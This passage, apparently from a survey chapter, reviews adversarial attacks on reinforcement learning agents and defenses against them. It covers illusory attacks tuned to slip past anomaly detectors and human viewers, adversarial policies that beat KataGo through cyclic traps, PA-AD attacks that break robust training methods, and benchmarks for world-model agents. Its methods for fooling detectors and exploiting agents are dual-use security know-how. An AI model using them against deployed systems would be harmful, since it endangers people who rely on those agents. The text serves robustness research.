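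In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that the best diffusion defenses withstand strong gradient attacks and learned adversaries even at large perturbation budgets. They attribute much of this success to a weakness of the attacks, which add noise to an image but rarely change what it depicts. In a driving simulator, for example, PGD changed each pixel by up to 15 grey levels without changing where the pedestrians appeared in the image.

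### Attacks that keep the sequence consistent

All these defenses assume that an attack leaves a trace, such as an impossible frame or an unusual run of actions. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, trained attackers not to leave one. An illusory attack minimizes the agent's return while keeping what the agent experiences statistically close to normal:

$$\min_\nu \; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathrm{KL}\big(\rho \,\|\, \rho_\nu\big) \le \epsilon$$

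Here $\rho$ is the distribution of whole sequences of observations and actions without an attacker, and $\rho_\nu$ is the same distribution under attack. In this formula $\epsilon$ limits how detectable the attack is, not how much it changes an observation. If $\epsilon = 0$, the attack is a perfect illusory attack.

A one-step example shows how an attack can do harm without being detectable from the agent's observations. An agent starts in state A a third of the time and in state B two thirds of the time, and earns 1 if its action fits the state. An ordinary attacker always shows the wrong state. The agent then earns nothing, but it sees A two thirds of the time, which reveals the attack after enough episodes. An illusory attacker always shows B when the state is A, but shows A only half the time when the state is B. The agent then sees A a third of the time, as it would without an attack,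 and earns 1/3. The illusory attacker does less damage than the ordinary one because it has to keep these frequencies unchanged.

For longer tasks, Franzmeyer and colleagues used symmetry to build perfect illusory attacks. In CartPole, the attacker shows the agent a mirror image of the starting position, then simulates how the mirrored pole would respond to each of the agent's actions. The agent sees itself balancing a pole well, and that pole obeys the laws of physics, but the real pole falls.

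They also trained attackers by reinforcement learning to stay within a perturbation budget. In practice, the training penalized any false observation that differed from the one predicted from the previous false observation and the agent's action. The attacker therefore uses much the same comparison as visual foresight.

The agents had a recent detector trained on clean episodes. It gives every step an anomaly score, adds up the excess over time and raises an alarm when the total is too high. The team set it to raise a false alarm in about 3% of clean episodes. The table shows the share of episodes it flagged, then the agent's return. The ordinary learned attack and the trained illusory attack both had a budget of 0.2, after scaling observations by their largest value:

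| Task | No attack | Ordinary learned attack | Trained illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3.2% / −189 | 100% / −1,387 | 3.6% / −980 | 3.0% / −1,205 |
| CartPole | 3.2% / 500 | 100% / 9 | 3.7% / 11 | 3.1% / 30 |
| HalfCheetah | 3.1% / 2,595 | 100% / −1,644 | 0% / −241 | 2.9% / 6 |
| Hopper | 2.8% / 958 | 95.6% / −762 | 1.6% / −261 | 3.1% / 679 |

The detector caught nearly every ordinary attack but flagged illusory attacks about as often as clean episodes, or less often. In CartPole, the trained illusory attack did almost as much damage as the ordinary one. The perfect attack was much weaker on Hopper, where the agent kept 71% of its return.

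People did no better than the detector. Ten graduate students watched short clips of CartPole and Pendulum and judged whether the system behaved as it had in an introductory video. They flagged 81% of the clips with ordinary learned attacks, 32% of those with illusory attacks and 34% of those with no attack.

The results for the trained attacks concern one detector, but the limit on perfect attacks applies to any detector that sees only the agent's observations and actions. If the two distributions are identical, such a detector must flag attacked episodes exactly as often as clean ones. For attacks that are not perfect, a standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits the difference:

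$$\text{detection rate} - \text{false alarm rate} \le \sqrt{\epsilon/2}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.02$ and a false alarm rate of 3%, no detector of this kind can catch more than 13% of attacks in a single episode. A defender could catch more by accepting a higher false alarm rate, but 3% is already a problem. If one episode in 1,000 is attacked, even a detector that catches every attack raises about 30 false alarms for each attack.

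To go undetected, the attacker also has to know how the environment responds to actions, and the environment has to be partly random. If a game always starts in the same position and each action has only one possible result, the agent can work out what it should see and detect any false observation. The defender can also use information that the attacker does not control. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the agent does not observe its reward while it acts. But an agent that learns its return after each episode, as Liu and colleagues' agents do, could notice that the return had dropped even though its observations looked normal.

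The tasks in these experiments have at most 17 numbers per observation, and Sun and colleagues say the method does not scale to images. Their attack, SHIFT, uses a diffusion model to generate false frames that look real and fit the preceding ones. It uses the agent's Q-values to steer the model towards frames that lead to bad actions. One version alters the current scene, for example by removing a pedestrian from a crosswalk. The other shows the agent an imaginary sequence in which the car has already passed the crosswalk.

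Sun and colleagues report that SHIFT defeated every defense they tested, including the diffusion defenses, and lowered returns by more than 50%. A denoiser cannot repair a frame that already looks real. But the attacker in these tests knew the policy and the defense, saw the true state at every step and controlled everything the agent saw. A car with a second sensor that the attacker could not alter might still detect the missing pedestrian.

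## Go programs beaten by legal moves

The attackers described so far falsify what an agent observes. Many real attackers cannot do that, but they can act in the same environment as the agent. A pedestrian, for example, cannot add noise to a self-driving car's camera image but can step in front of the car. Researchers use the term adversarial policy for an opponent that makes only legal moves and wins by exploiting an agent's mistakes rather than by playing well.

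### Robots that win by lying down

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, trained such opponents for contests between two simulated robots. The agents they attacked, called victims, had learned by playing against older versions of their opponents for at least 680 million steps. The attacker could see the victim's actions but not the inside of its network. Because the victim's policy stays fixed, the attacker again faces an ordinary MDP:

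$$T_\alpha(s' \mid s, a_\alpha) = \sum_{a_v} \pi_v(a_v \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_v)$$

Here $a_\alpha$ is the attacker's action, $a_v$ the victim's, and $T$ the probability of the next state given both. Unlike in an observation attack, the policy receives the true state $s$, and the attacker's action affects the next state.

The team trained each attacker with PPO for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training. In one contest, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker won 47% of the games, while the adversarial blocker won 86% without ever standing up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without touching it.

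To find out why, the team hid the blocker's movements by always showing the runner a blocker in a typical starting position. With this change, the runner beat the adversarial blocker 99% of the time, but it lost to the normal blocker in 78% of games, up from 47%. The attack therefore worked through the runner's observations, even though they were all accurate without this change. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time, so strange behavior alone was not enough.

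The attack was weaker in sumo wrestling, where a robot that falls over loses. Against two of the three humanoid wrestlers, the adversarial policy won less often than normal opponents did. The attack did even worse between four-legged robots. A humanoid opponent's position takes 24 numbers to describe and a four-legged one's takes 15, so the team suspects that victims are more vulnerable when the attacker can influence more of what they observe, though the two kinds of robot also differ in other ways.

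### Why a limit on pixel changes does not describe this threat

An adversarial policy doesn't alter the agent's observations, so its perturbation budget is zero. An agent with any of the certificates described earlier could still lose every game against such a policy.

A larger budget would not help. A blocker lying on the ground differs from a standing one in almost every joint position, so a budget large enough to cover that difference would cover many positions that call for a different response. It would also allow false observations that no opponent could cause, such as a blocker with its joints in impossible places.

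Gleave and colleagues tried adversarial training by training the runner further against the adversarial blocker, which cut that blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A runner trained only against this blocker lost its skill against the normal one. Mixing the two opponents mostly prevented this, but the normal blocker still won 57% of the games, up from 48%. The team then trained new adversarial blockers against the retrained runners, and these won at least as often as the original adversarial blocker had before the retraining. The new blockers tripped the runner instead of confusing it, which Gleave and colleagues took as a sign that more rounds of training might help.

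These robots were not especially skilled, so better players might not share their weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this possibility on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

### The attack on KataGo

KataGo learns by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses both to look ahead. The number of visits measures how much KataGo searches before each move. Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo with 4,096 visits is much stronger than the best human players.

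They trained the attacker in much the same way, with three changes:

1. The attacker plays against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves, since its goal is to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it.
2. When the attacker's search reaches a position where KataGo is to move, it runs KataGo's network to predict the reply. This requires a copy of the program but not access to the network's weights.
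3. The attacker starts with random weights and would lose almost every game against the full program. It therefore begins against an early version of KataGo and moves on to later versions, and then to more search, as its win rate rises.

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after only 20 days of computing on one V100 graphics processor. It got KataGo to pass too early, so the game ended while the attacker still had a few stones in KataGo's territory. Under the computer rules in use, KataGo got no points for that territory. The team stopped this by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still affect the result, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games.

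Wang and colleagues trained another attacker against the repaired program, and this one exploited a more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The new attacker places a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, but it does not treat the ring as being in danger, and losing so many stones at once decides the game. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

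This attack, known as the cyclic attack, also worked when the team removed the restriction on passing:

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

The attacker used only 600 visits per move throughout. More search helps KataGo, but 10 million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The attacker's 72% win rate comes from only 50 games, so it could be off by about 12 percentage points in either direction.

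Training the attacker took 2,223 GPU-days, which Wang and colleagues put at 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. A later, higher estimate of KataGo's training compute lowers this to 10%. The attacker beats KataGo but is not a good Go player, since it loses easily to amateurs whom KataGo beats. Self-play training can miss this kind of weakness because a program that never attacks in this way doesn't have to learn the defense.

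People can also use the attack without a computer's help. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and won more than 90% of his own against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used the attack to beat several other leading Go programs. The trained attacker did much worse against programs it had not trained against, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. The attack evidently transfers better when a person plays it, perhaps because a person can adapt the plan when the program replies differently.

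### Training on positions built by hand

From December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, started 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions in which the attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo, even with KataGo limited to 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits using a slightly different form of the same attack.

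Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions of KataGo in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* A new cyclic attacker won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits. Another attacker found a different mistake, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot take one back because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. This "gift" attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, but it did worse than the cyclic attack when KataGo searched more. Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudged these positions, so his training against cyclic attacks probably had not caused the mistake.

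Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May, the gift attacker's win rate had fallen from 91% to 0% and the cyclic attacker's from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained the 2023 cyclic attacker against the May version for another 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the compute used to train KataGo by then. The retrained attacker won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536, by getting KataGo to build a larger, longer ring.

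### Nine rounds of attack and defense

Wu made only a tiny share of the practice games adversarial, partly to protect KataGo's normal play. Tseng and colleagues also trained a defender that played 18% of its games against an attacker and the rest against itself. Starting from the KataGo network of 2022, they trained the defender against the current attacker, then trained the attacker against the new defender, and repeated this nine times. Unlike in ATLA, each side usually trained until it was winning most of its games or stopped improving.

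Each defender learned to beat the attackers it had trained against, including those from earlier rounds. At 256 visits, each defender won more than 95% of its games against the latest of these attackers. But the ninth attacker, which no defender had trained against, won 59% of its games against the final defender at 4,096 visits.

The team also trained a separate attacker that had never played the earlier defenders. Its training took 1,401 GPU-days, 5% of the defender's total. It won 81% of its games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the defense had made some attacks harder, at least when the program searched deeply. The defense also reduced normal playing strength, since the original KataGo beat the final defender in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits.

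### A different network architecture

KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer combines information mainly from neighboring points on the board. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for whether a group is safe, and that the rule might fail for large groups. Tseng and colleagues tested this idea with a vision transformer, whose layers can compare distant points directly. They trained it from scratch by self-play and judged it as strong as top human players at 32,768 visits.

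The original attacker, which had never played this transformer-based program, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. That rate is low, but remarkable for an attacker that loses to amateurs. After further training, the attacker won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Convolutional networks are therefore not the sole cause of the weakness, and Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play. A deeper transformer might still be less vulnerable.

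This table compares the defenses. An attacker's training includes that of any earlier attacker it started from, and the figure for the nine rounds includes KataGo's original training and the first eight rounds of attackers:

| Defended program | Its training, GPU-days | Older attack wins | New attack wins | New attacker's training, GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 33,482 | 0% | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 | 4,476 (13%) |
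| KataGo, May 2024 | 41,511 | 3% at 4,096 visits | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 | 3,671 (9%) |
| Nine rounds | 28,296 | About 3% at 300 visits | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 | 7,337 (26%) |
| Vision transformer | 563 | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits | 2,632 (467%) |

Mixing convolutional and transformer layers may help more. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) alternated the two in one network and trained it on a million games between strong human players. They report that in 24 games from the original cyclic attack, its chance of success fell from 70% against a purely convolutional network to 24% against the mixed one. However, that attack also did badly against every defense in the table, so the mixed network would need to be tested against an attacker trained to beat it.

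### The cost of attack and of defense

Stopping a known attack takes relatively little compute. Over the nine rounds, the defender's training took 282 GPU-days and the attacker's took 5,114, or 18 times as much. The attacker still beat the defender in the end because it trained last, against a finished program, and needed only one version of the attack that the defender had not learned to stop.

It is less clear whether defense makes the next attack take more computing. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research institute FAR.AI, new attacks took more computing than attacks on an undefended KataGo. That holds when the defended program searches deeply. But at 256 visits, the separate attacker passed a 60% win rate against the nine-round defender after about 500 GPU-days, less than the original attacker needed against undefended KataGo. Comparing the computing used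 in the nine rounds does not settle the question either, because the team stopped training the attackers at different points.

An attack in the table shows a real weakness only if it took much less compute to train than the defender or wins in a way that no good player would, because anyone with as much compute as the defender used could train an equally strong program and win half the games. The attack on the transformer took more than four times as much compute as the transformer itself. Most of that went into training the original attacker, but even the extra training took 73% as much compute as the transformer. A human expert could repeat the attack by hand, which is better evidence of a weakness.

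More seriously, the repairs do not generalize. A person who learns to defend against one ring, by capturing the stones inside, can defend against nearly all of them, but the networks seem to learn each kind of ring separately. Tseng and colleagues' attackers varied the size of the ring, its place on the board and the shape of the group inside, and a defender that could handle one variation often failed on the next. Rings seldom appear in normal games, so self-play gives the network little practice with them. The ban on early passing worked better because it ruled out every version of the mistake. A similar rule for rings would be hard to write, since surrounding an enemy group is often good play.

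Tseng and colleagues suggest that attack methods needing less compute would let a defender train against many more variations of an attack, and that better learning methods would let it generalize from a few. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or updating the program while it is under attack. All these attackers had unlimited practice against a program that never changed, and updating it would remove that advantage. But Gleave and colleagues point out that developers of safety-critical systems usually freeze them after testing, because further learning could introduce new faults.

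### Whether Go is a fair test

Tseng and colleagues chose Go because they expected defense to be easier there than in most settings. Go programs play far better than people, and an attacker can make only a limited number of legal moves. One player's gain is the other's loss, so in principle a program does not have to play worse against normal opponents to be safe against unusual ones. The defenders also knew which attack they had to stop. They argue that if defense fails under these conditions, it will probably be harder in settings without these advantages.

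But Go also favors the attacker in some ways. The attacker makes half the moves and can spend a hundred or more of them preparing a trap without being detected. It loses nothing by failing in practice games, and capturing a single group can decide the game. A driver trying to cause a self-driving car to crash has much less control over what happens and risks injury with each attempt. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable and call for tests in other games and settings.

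The robot contests show that the problem is not confined to Go or to long plans, since the runner fell over within a single short race. But relative to humans, the robots were much weaker than KataGo, so the contests provide little evidence about highly capable agents. Gleave and colleagues avoided cooperative tasks because even the best possible policy may be exploitable in them. In driving, for example, a car that always brakes for pedestrians is behaving correctly, but anyone can stop it by standing in the road.

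Wider tests may become easier to run. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for situations in which an agent plays badly, without training an opponent to create them. It works with any type of network and keeps a varied collection of the situations it finds. That variety would be especially useful to a defender, because each attacker trained against KataGo tended to repeat one kind of trap.

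## Published defenses tested again with stronger attacks

The repairs to KataGo worked until someone trained a new attacker against the repaired program. Defenses against observation attacks need the same kind of test, but few have been tested this way. Researchers working on image classifiers learned earlier how much an adaptive attack can change a defense's test results.

### Masked gradients in image classifiers

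In 2015 Papernot and colleagues proposed defensive distillation, which trains a second network to reproduce the class probabilities of a first. During training, both networks divide their raw scores by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities, and at test time the temperature is set back to 1. Distillation cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. A year later, Carlini and Wagner built attacks that succeeded against distilled networks 100% of the time.

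Distillation had only hidden the gradient. Two classes with probabilities of 90% and 10% at a temperature of 20 have raw scores about 44 apart. At a temperature of 1, the same gap gives the second class a probability of about $10^{-19}$, and the gradient of the loss rounds to zero. FGSM then has no gradient to follow, although the image may be as close to the wrong class as before. Carlini and Wagner avoided this problem by computing gradients from the raw scores.

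This effect is known as gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found it in seven of nine defenses from a single conference and defeated six completely and one partly. If a defense had no usable gradient, they substituted a similar function that had one. If a defense was randomized, they averaged the gradient over many draws. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen more defenses whose developers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks. That year, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues started RobustBench, a public leaderboard that runs the same four attacks on every classifier.

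Distillation appeared as a defense for agents after it had failed for classifiers, but in a different form from the one Carlini and Wagner broke. Ilahi and colleagues count Rusu and colleagues' 2015 copying method as a defense, though it was meant for compressing and combining policies. In *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Fischer, Mirman and Vechev (2019) trained a student network to copy a DQN agent, but the protection comes from the student's robust training. In *Defending Adversarial Attacks without Adversarial Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Qu and colleagues (2020) relied on the copying itself, with a penalty on the size of the student's gradient. A small gradient can mean that the policy is stable or that its weaknesses are hidden.

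An attack that doesn't use gradients can show whether a defense is robust or only masks gradients. The learned adversary in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* is one such attack. It treats the agent as part of the environment and needs only the states and rewards, so gradient masking can't stop it. However, the attack works less well when observations are large.

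### How PA-AD divides the work

A learned adversary has to choose a change for every number the agent observes, which for a stack of four Atari frames means 28,224 numbers. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, found that this kind of adversary learned almost nothing on Atari. Their own attack, PA-AD, has far fewer choices to make, because an Atari game has at most 18 actions. It splits the attack between two parts:

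1. The director, a neural network, observes the true state and chooses a direction in which to change the policy's output.
2. The actor, which does no learning, uses the policy's gradient to find a perturbation within the budget that moves the output as far as possible in that direction.
3. The agent acts on the altered observation, and the director receives the agent's reward with the sign reversed.

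For a direction $d$, the actor's task is

$$\hat{s} = \arg\max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \big\|\pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s}) - \pi(\cdot \mid s)\big\| \quad \text{with the change pointing along } d$$

Suppose a policy gives "up" a probability of 60%, "stay" 30% and "down" 10%. The director might select a shift in probability from "up" to "down" that leaves "stay" unchanged, and the actor then searches for the frame that causes the largest such shift. A DQN agent always takes its top action, so the director only selects a target action. Against a robot, it selects a target command for the joints.

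Sun and colleagues prove that at least one of the strongest attacks pushes the policy as far as the budget allows in each state, so the director can ignore weaker pushes. In practice, when the policy is stochastic, the actor solves a relaxed version of its task and the proof no longer applies. Unlike the older learned adversary, PA-AD also needs the policy's weights.

The director matters because attacks that consider only one step at a time can accidentally help the agent. For example, suppose a robot can take the stairs or a ramp. The ramp is worth 8. The stairs are worth 10 if the robot gets down safely, which it does 90% of the time, and 0 if it falls. It takes the stairs 60% of the time, and an attacker can shift any of these probabilities by 40 percentage points. An attack that always makes the better action less likely sends the robot to the ramp 80% of the time and makes it fall on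 half of its trips down the stairs. The robot then earns 7.4 on average. An attacker who plans ahead sends it to the stairs every time and makes it fall half the time, so it earns an average of 5. Sun and colleagues use a similar two-step example to prove that the one-step attack can miss the worst case.

PA-AD needed only very small perturbations to sharply lower the returns of undefended DQN agents. In Pong, a budget of 0.0002, about a twentieth of one grey level, lowered the return from 21 to −21. At the same budget, FGSM lowered it to −10, and the older learned adversary lowered it only to 20. In RoadRunner, PA-AD lowered the return from 46,278 to 0 with a budget of 0.0005.

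Sun and colleagues also compared a Pong agent with an image classifier of similar design. With a perturbation budget of 0.005, PGD could make the agent give a randomly chosen answer 100% of the time, compared with 15% for the classifier. They suggest that classifiers learn to score the right answer well above the others, while DQN learns only to estimate returns accurately, so its scores for different actions can be nearly equal. Choosing one such action over another makes little difference to the return, so many forced actions in Pong would do no harm, and the comparison exaggerates how much more dangerous the attack is to the agent.

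### The same robots under successive attacks

The table covers two defenses. SA-PPO was trained with a penalty, and the version of ATLA shown here adds memory and training against a learned adversary to that penalty. The earlier attacks are random noise, MAD, robust Sarsa and, for some agents, two weaker methods. The SA-PPO paper relied on attacks of this kind, and the ATLA paper also used the learned adversary. Returns without an attack match across the papers, so they apparently tested the same agents.

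| Task | Agent | Clean return | Lowest under earlier attacks | Learned adversary | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | PPO | 3,167 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Hopper | SA-PPO | 3,705 | 1,130 | 1,076 | 856 |
| Hopper | ATLA | 3,291 | 2,244 | 1,772 | 1,232 |
| Walker2d | PPO | 4,472 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| Walker2d | SA-PPO | 4,487 | 3,668 | 2,908 | 1,042 |
| Walker2d | ATLA | 3,842 | 3,239 | 3,663 | 1,224 |
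| HalfCheetah | PPO | 7,117 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| HalfCheetah | SA-PPO | 3,632 | 3,283 | 3,028 | 2,512 |
| HalfCheetah | ATLA | 6,157 | 4,806 | 5,058 | 2,576 |
| Ant | PPO | 5,687 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |
| Ant | SA-PPO | 4,292 | 3,412 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
| Ant | ATLA | 5,359 | 4,136 | 3,765 | 220 |

On Ant, PA-AD broke both defenses, SA-PPO and ATLA. The defended robots did better than the ordinary one only because they ran backwards more slowly. On Walker2d, SA-PPO's lead over ordinary PPO fell from 1,822 points under the older learned adversary to 238 under PA-AD. On Hopper, SA-PPO kept a lead of about 700 points and ATLA about 1,070. The defenses held up best on HalfCheetah, where SA-PPO kept 69% of its clean return and ATLA 42%, although SA-PPO's clean return was only half the ordinary agent's.

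These failures are probably not cases of gradient masking. PA-AD's actor also uses the policy's gradients, and it takes only a single step in most of these experiments, so the gradients must have been informative. The earlier gradient attacks were weaker because they did not plan ahead. A stronger penalty doesn't solve this. In the ATLA paper's experiments on Hopper, raising the penalty never made SA-PPO as robust as ATLA, and at the highest setting SA-PPO's clean return fell to 1,436.

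The older attacks also gave inconsistent results. Zhang and colleagues had tested an SA-PPO agent with the same clean return on Walker2d and reported a lowest return of 2,076, well below the 3,668 in the table. The later tests may have used a less thorough robust Sarsa search.

PA-AD is not always the strongest attack. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* tested newly trained PPO agents. On Hopper, the older learned adversary lowered the return to 79, while PA-AD lowered it only to 823. On Ant, PA-AD was stronger, lowering the return to −3,107 compared with −1,398 for the older adversary. PA-ATLA, which trains agents against PA-AD, achieved a return of 2,986 on Ant under that attack, compared with 220 for ATLA. On Hopper, however, PA-ATLA's return was 2,521 under PA-AD but 1,529 under the older adversary, less than ATLA's 1,772. A defender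 who tests only against the newest attack can therefore overestimate an agent's robustness.

### SA-DQN and RADIAL on Atari

Sun and colleagues also attacked Atari agents that the developers of SA-DQN and RADIAL had released. Both developers had tested their agents with PGD:

| Game and budget | Agent | Clean return | PGD | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner, 1/255 | SA-DQN | 46,440 | 40,422 | 38,652 |
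| RoadRunner, 1/255 | RADIAL-DQN | 39,102 | 41,824 | 38,214 |
| RoadRunner, 3/255 | RADIAL-DQN | 39,102 | 9,808 | 1,366 |
| RoadRunner, 3/255 | RADIAL-A3C | 30,854 | 30,198 | 29,768 |
| BankHeist, 1/255 | SA-DQN | 1,237 | 1,235 | 1,237 |
| BankHeist, 1/255 | RADIAL-DQN | 1,060 | 991 | 999 |
| BankHeist, 3/255 | RADIAL-DQN | 1,060 | 801 | 397 |
| BankHeist, 3/255 | RADIAL-A3C | 847 | 644 | 620 |

When perturbations were limited to one grey level, PA-AD barely reduced any of these agents' scores. SA-DQN's result in BankHeist is the most secure, because more than 98% of its actions there are proven not to change under any perturbation of that size. In RoadRunner the proportion is only about 47%, and SA-DQN scored 0 on the greedy worst-case measure introduced by Oikarinen and colleagues. That measure can exaggerate the danger, but an attack much stronger than PA-AD may exist.

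At a budget of three grey levels, RADIAL-DQN collapsed in RoadRunner and lost more than half its return in BankHeist, while RADIAL-A3C kept nearly all its return in RoadRunner and 73% in BankHeist. How well RADIAL training worked therefore depended on the learning algorithm. Oikarinen and colleagues had reported a return of 39,560 for RADIAL-DQN in RoadRunner under PGD at the same budget, four times what Sun and colleagues measured. Their agent also had a higher return without an attack, 44,495, so the two teams probably tested different agents.

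### Changes to the screen that need no access to the policy

All these attacks respect a limit on how far each pixel can change. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, made changes that ignore this limit and require no knowledge of the policy. They alter the brightness and contrast, blur the image, add compression artifacts, rotate it slightly, shift it by a pixel or two, or change the perspective. Korkmaz measured the damage as a share of the most the agent could lose:

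$$\frac{\text{clean score} - \text{attacked score}}{\text{clean score} - \text{lowest possible score}}$$

In BankHeist, shifting the screen by one pixel in each direction caused 98.5% of the possible damage to an ordinary agent, and rotating it by 1.4 degrees caused 99.7%. SA-DQN and RADIAL agents did little better. Across six kinds of change in BankHeist and Pong, they suffered at least 80% of the possible damage in every case but one. Blurring the BankHeist screen caused only 0.3% of the possible damage to SA-DQN, compared with 98% to the ordinary agent.

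Korkmaz goes further and concludes that robustly trained agents are less robust than ordinary ones. The evidence comes from tests that varied the strength of each change, not from the scores just described, where all the agents lost nearly all their score. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to the brightness made a robustly trained agent fail completely but hardly affected an ordinary one. Korkmaz attributes this to robust training, which protects mainly against the fine-grained noise that gradient attacks add and leaves agents more exposed to broad changes such as brightness.

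These results do not show that SA-DQN or RADIAL fail within the limits they were trained for. If the brightness values are grey levels, as they seem to be, even the smallest brightness change is three times the one-level budget used to train SA-DQN, and a one-pixel shift also exceeds that budget. But a person would barely notice many of these changes, and real cameras move and operate in different lighting, so a limit on how much each pixel can change excludes many changes that an agent should tolerate.

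More conventional attacks may not need the policy's weights either. In an earlier paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (2021), Korkmaz tested whether a harmful direction computed in one state also works in other states, in other games and against other learning algorithms, using random directions for comparison. Korkmaz reports that policies share such directions, and that robustly trained agents share some with ordinary ones.

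### Why a thorough test costs so much

Testing an agent thoroughly is harder than running an attack on each image and counting a classifier's errors, because the researcher has to train a new attacker against the agent. Training often fails, so one attacker is not enough. On Walker2d, Sun and colleagues tried 216 combinations of training settings for the older learned adversary against an ordinary PPO agent. Only one brought the agent's return below 2,000. Most left it between 4,000 and 4,500, close to its clean return of 4,472, so a researcher who tried only a few settings might have concluded that an undefended agent was robust. Thirty settings chosen at random would have had a 14% chance of including the one that worked.

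PA-AD is more reliable. About 10% of its settings lowered the return to between 500 and 1,000, so 30 randomly chosen settings would have had a 96% chance of including at least one of these. Sun and colleagues still trained 50 attackers against each robot and reported the strongest. Training one attacker took about 1.4 hours on a graphics processor for each of the three smaller robots and 3.8 hours for Ant, so training all 200 would take about 17 days on one processor.

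That covers only one agent per task, and agents trained in the same way can differ greatly. Repeating the test on 21 agents per method, as the ATLA paper did with its own attacks, would take one processor almost a year per defense. Researchers can run attackers in parallel or try fewer of them on most agents, but using fewer attackers tends to make a defense look better than it is.

### Agents that learn a model of their environment

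Most of the agents in these tests react directly to what they observe. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests four agents from the Dreamer family, which also learn a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next. Each agent compresses camera images into an internal state, carries that state forward from step to step, and learns its policy partly from episodes generated by its world model. The benchmark covers 20 simulated tasks, half involving manipulation with a robot arm and half involving general control, such as walking and balancing.

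The attacks use FGSM and ten-step PGD with five aims: to change the policy's action probabilities, make its actions more random, lower its estimate of future return, push the internal state away from its true value, or make that state differ from the model's prediction. Only the last two aims are specific to world models.

The main score is the average return over a range of budgets, scaled so that 1 is perfect. The most robust agent, R2-Dreamer, scored 0.87 on the robot-arm tasks with random noise and 0.47 to 0.65 under the five attacks. On the control tasks, it scored 0.82 with noise and 0.35 to 0.42 under attack.

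The most damaging attacks were usually not specific to world models. Across 80 combinations of agent and task, lowering the estimated return did the most damage 32 times and making actions more random 28 times. The two attacks specific to world models, on the internal state and on predictions, came first only four times each, although the abstract describes them as potentially as damaging as attacks on the policy.

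Timing mattered too. These are R2-Dreamer's average scores on four of the control tasks, with random noise included in the average:

| Frames altered | Score |
|---|---|
| All | 0.58 |
| First half of the episode | 0.75 |
| Second half | 0.81 |
| Every second frame | 0.77 |
| Every fourth frame | 0.94 |
| Every sixth frame | 0.96 |

Altering every fourth frame did almost no damage. Lin and colleagues' timed attack on Atari did more while altering a similar share of frames, but it chose the moments that mattered, and the agents and tasks were also different. Zhang, Tan and colleagues attribute the greater damage from early attacks to errors that persist in the agent's memory. But an early error can also leave a robot on the ground, which would hurt an agent without memory just as much. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

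The team then placed simple filters in front of the agents and measured how much of the lost return each one restored:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{return with filter} - \text{attacked return}}{\text{clean return} - \text{attacked return}}$$

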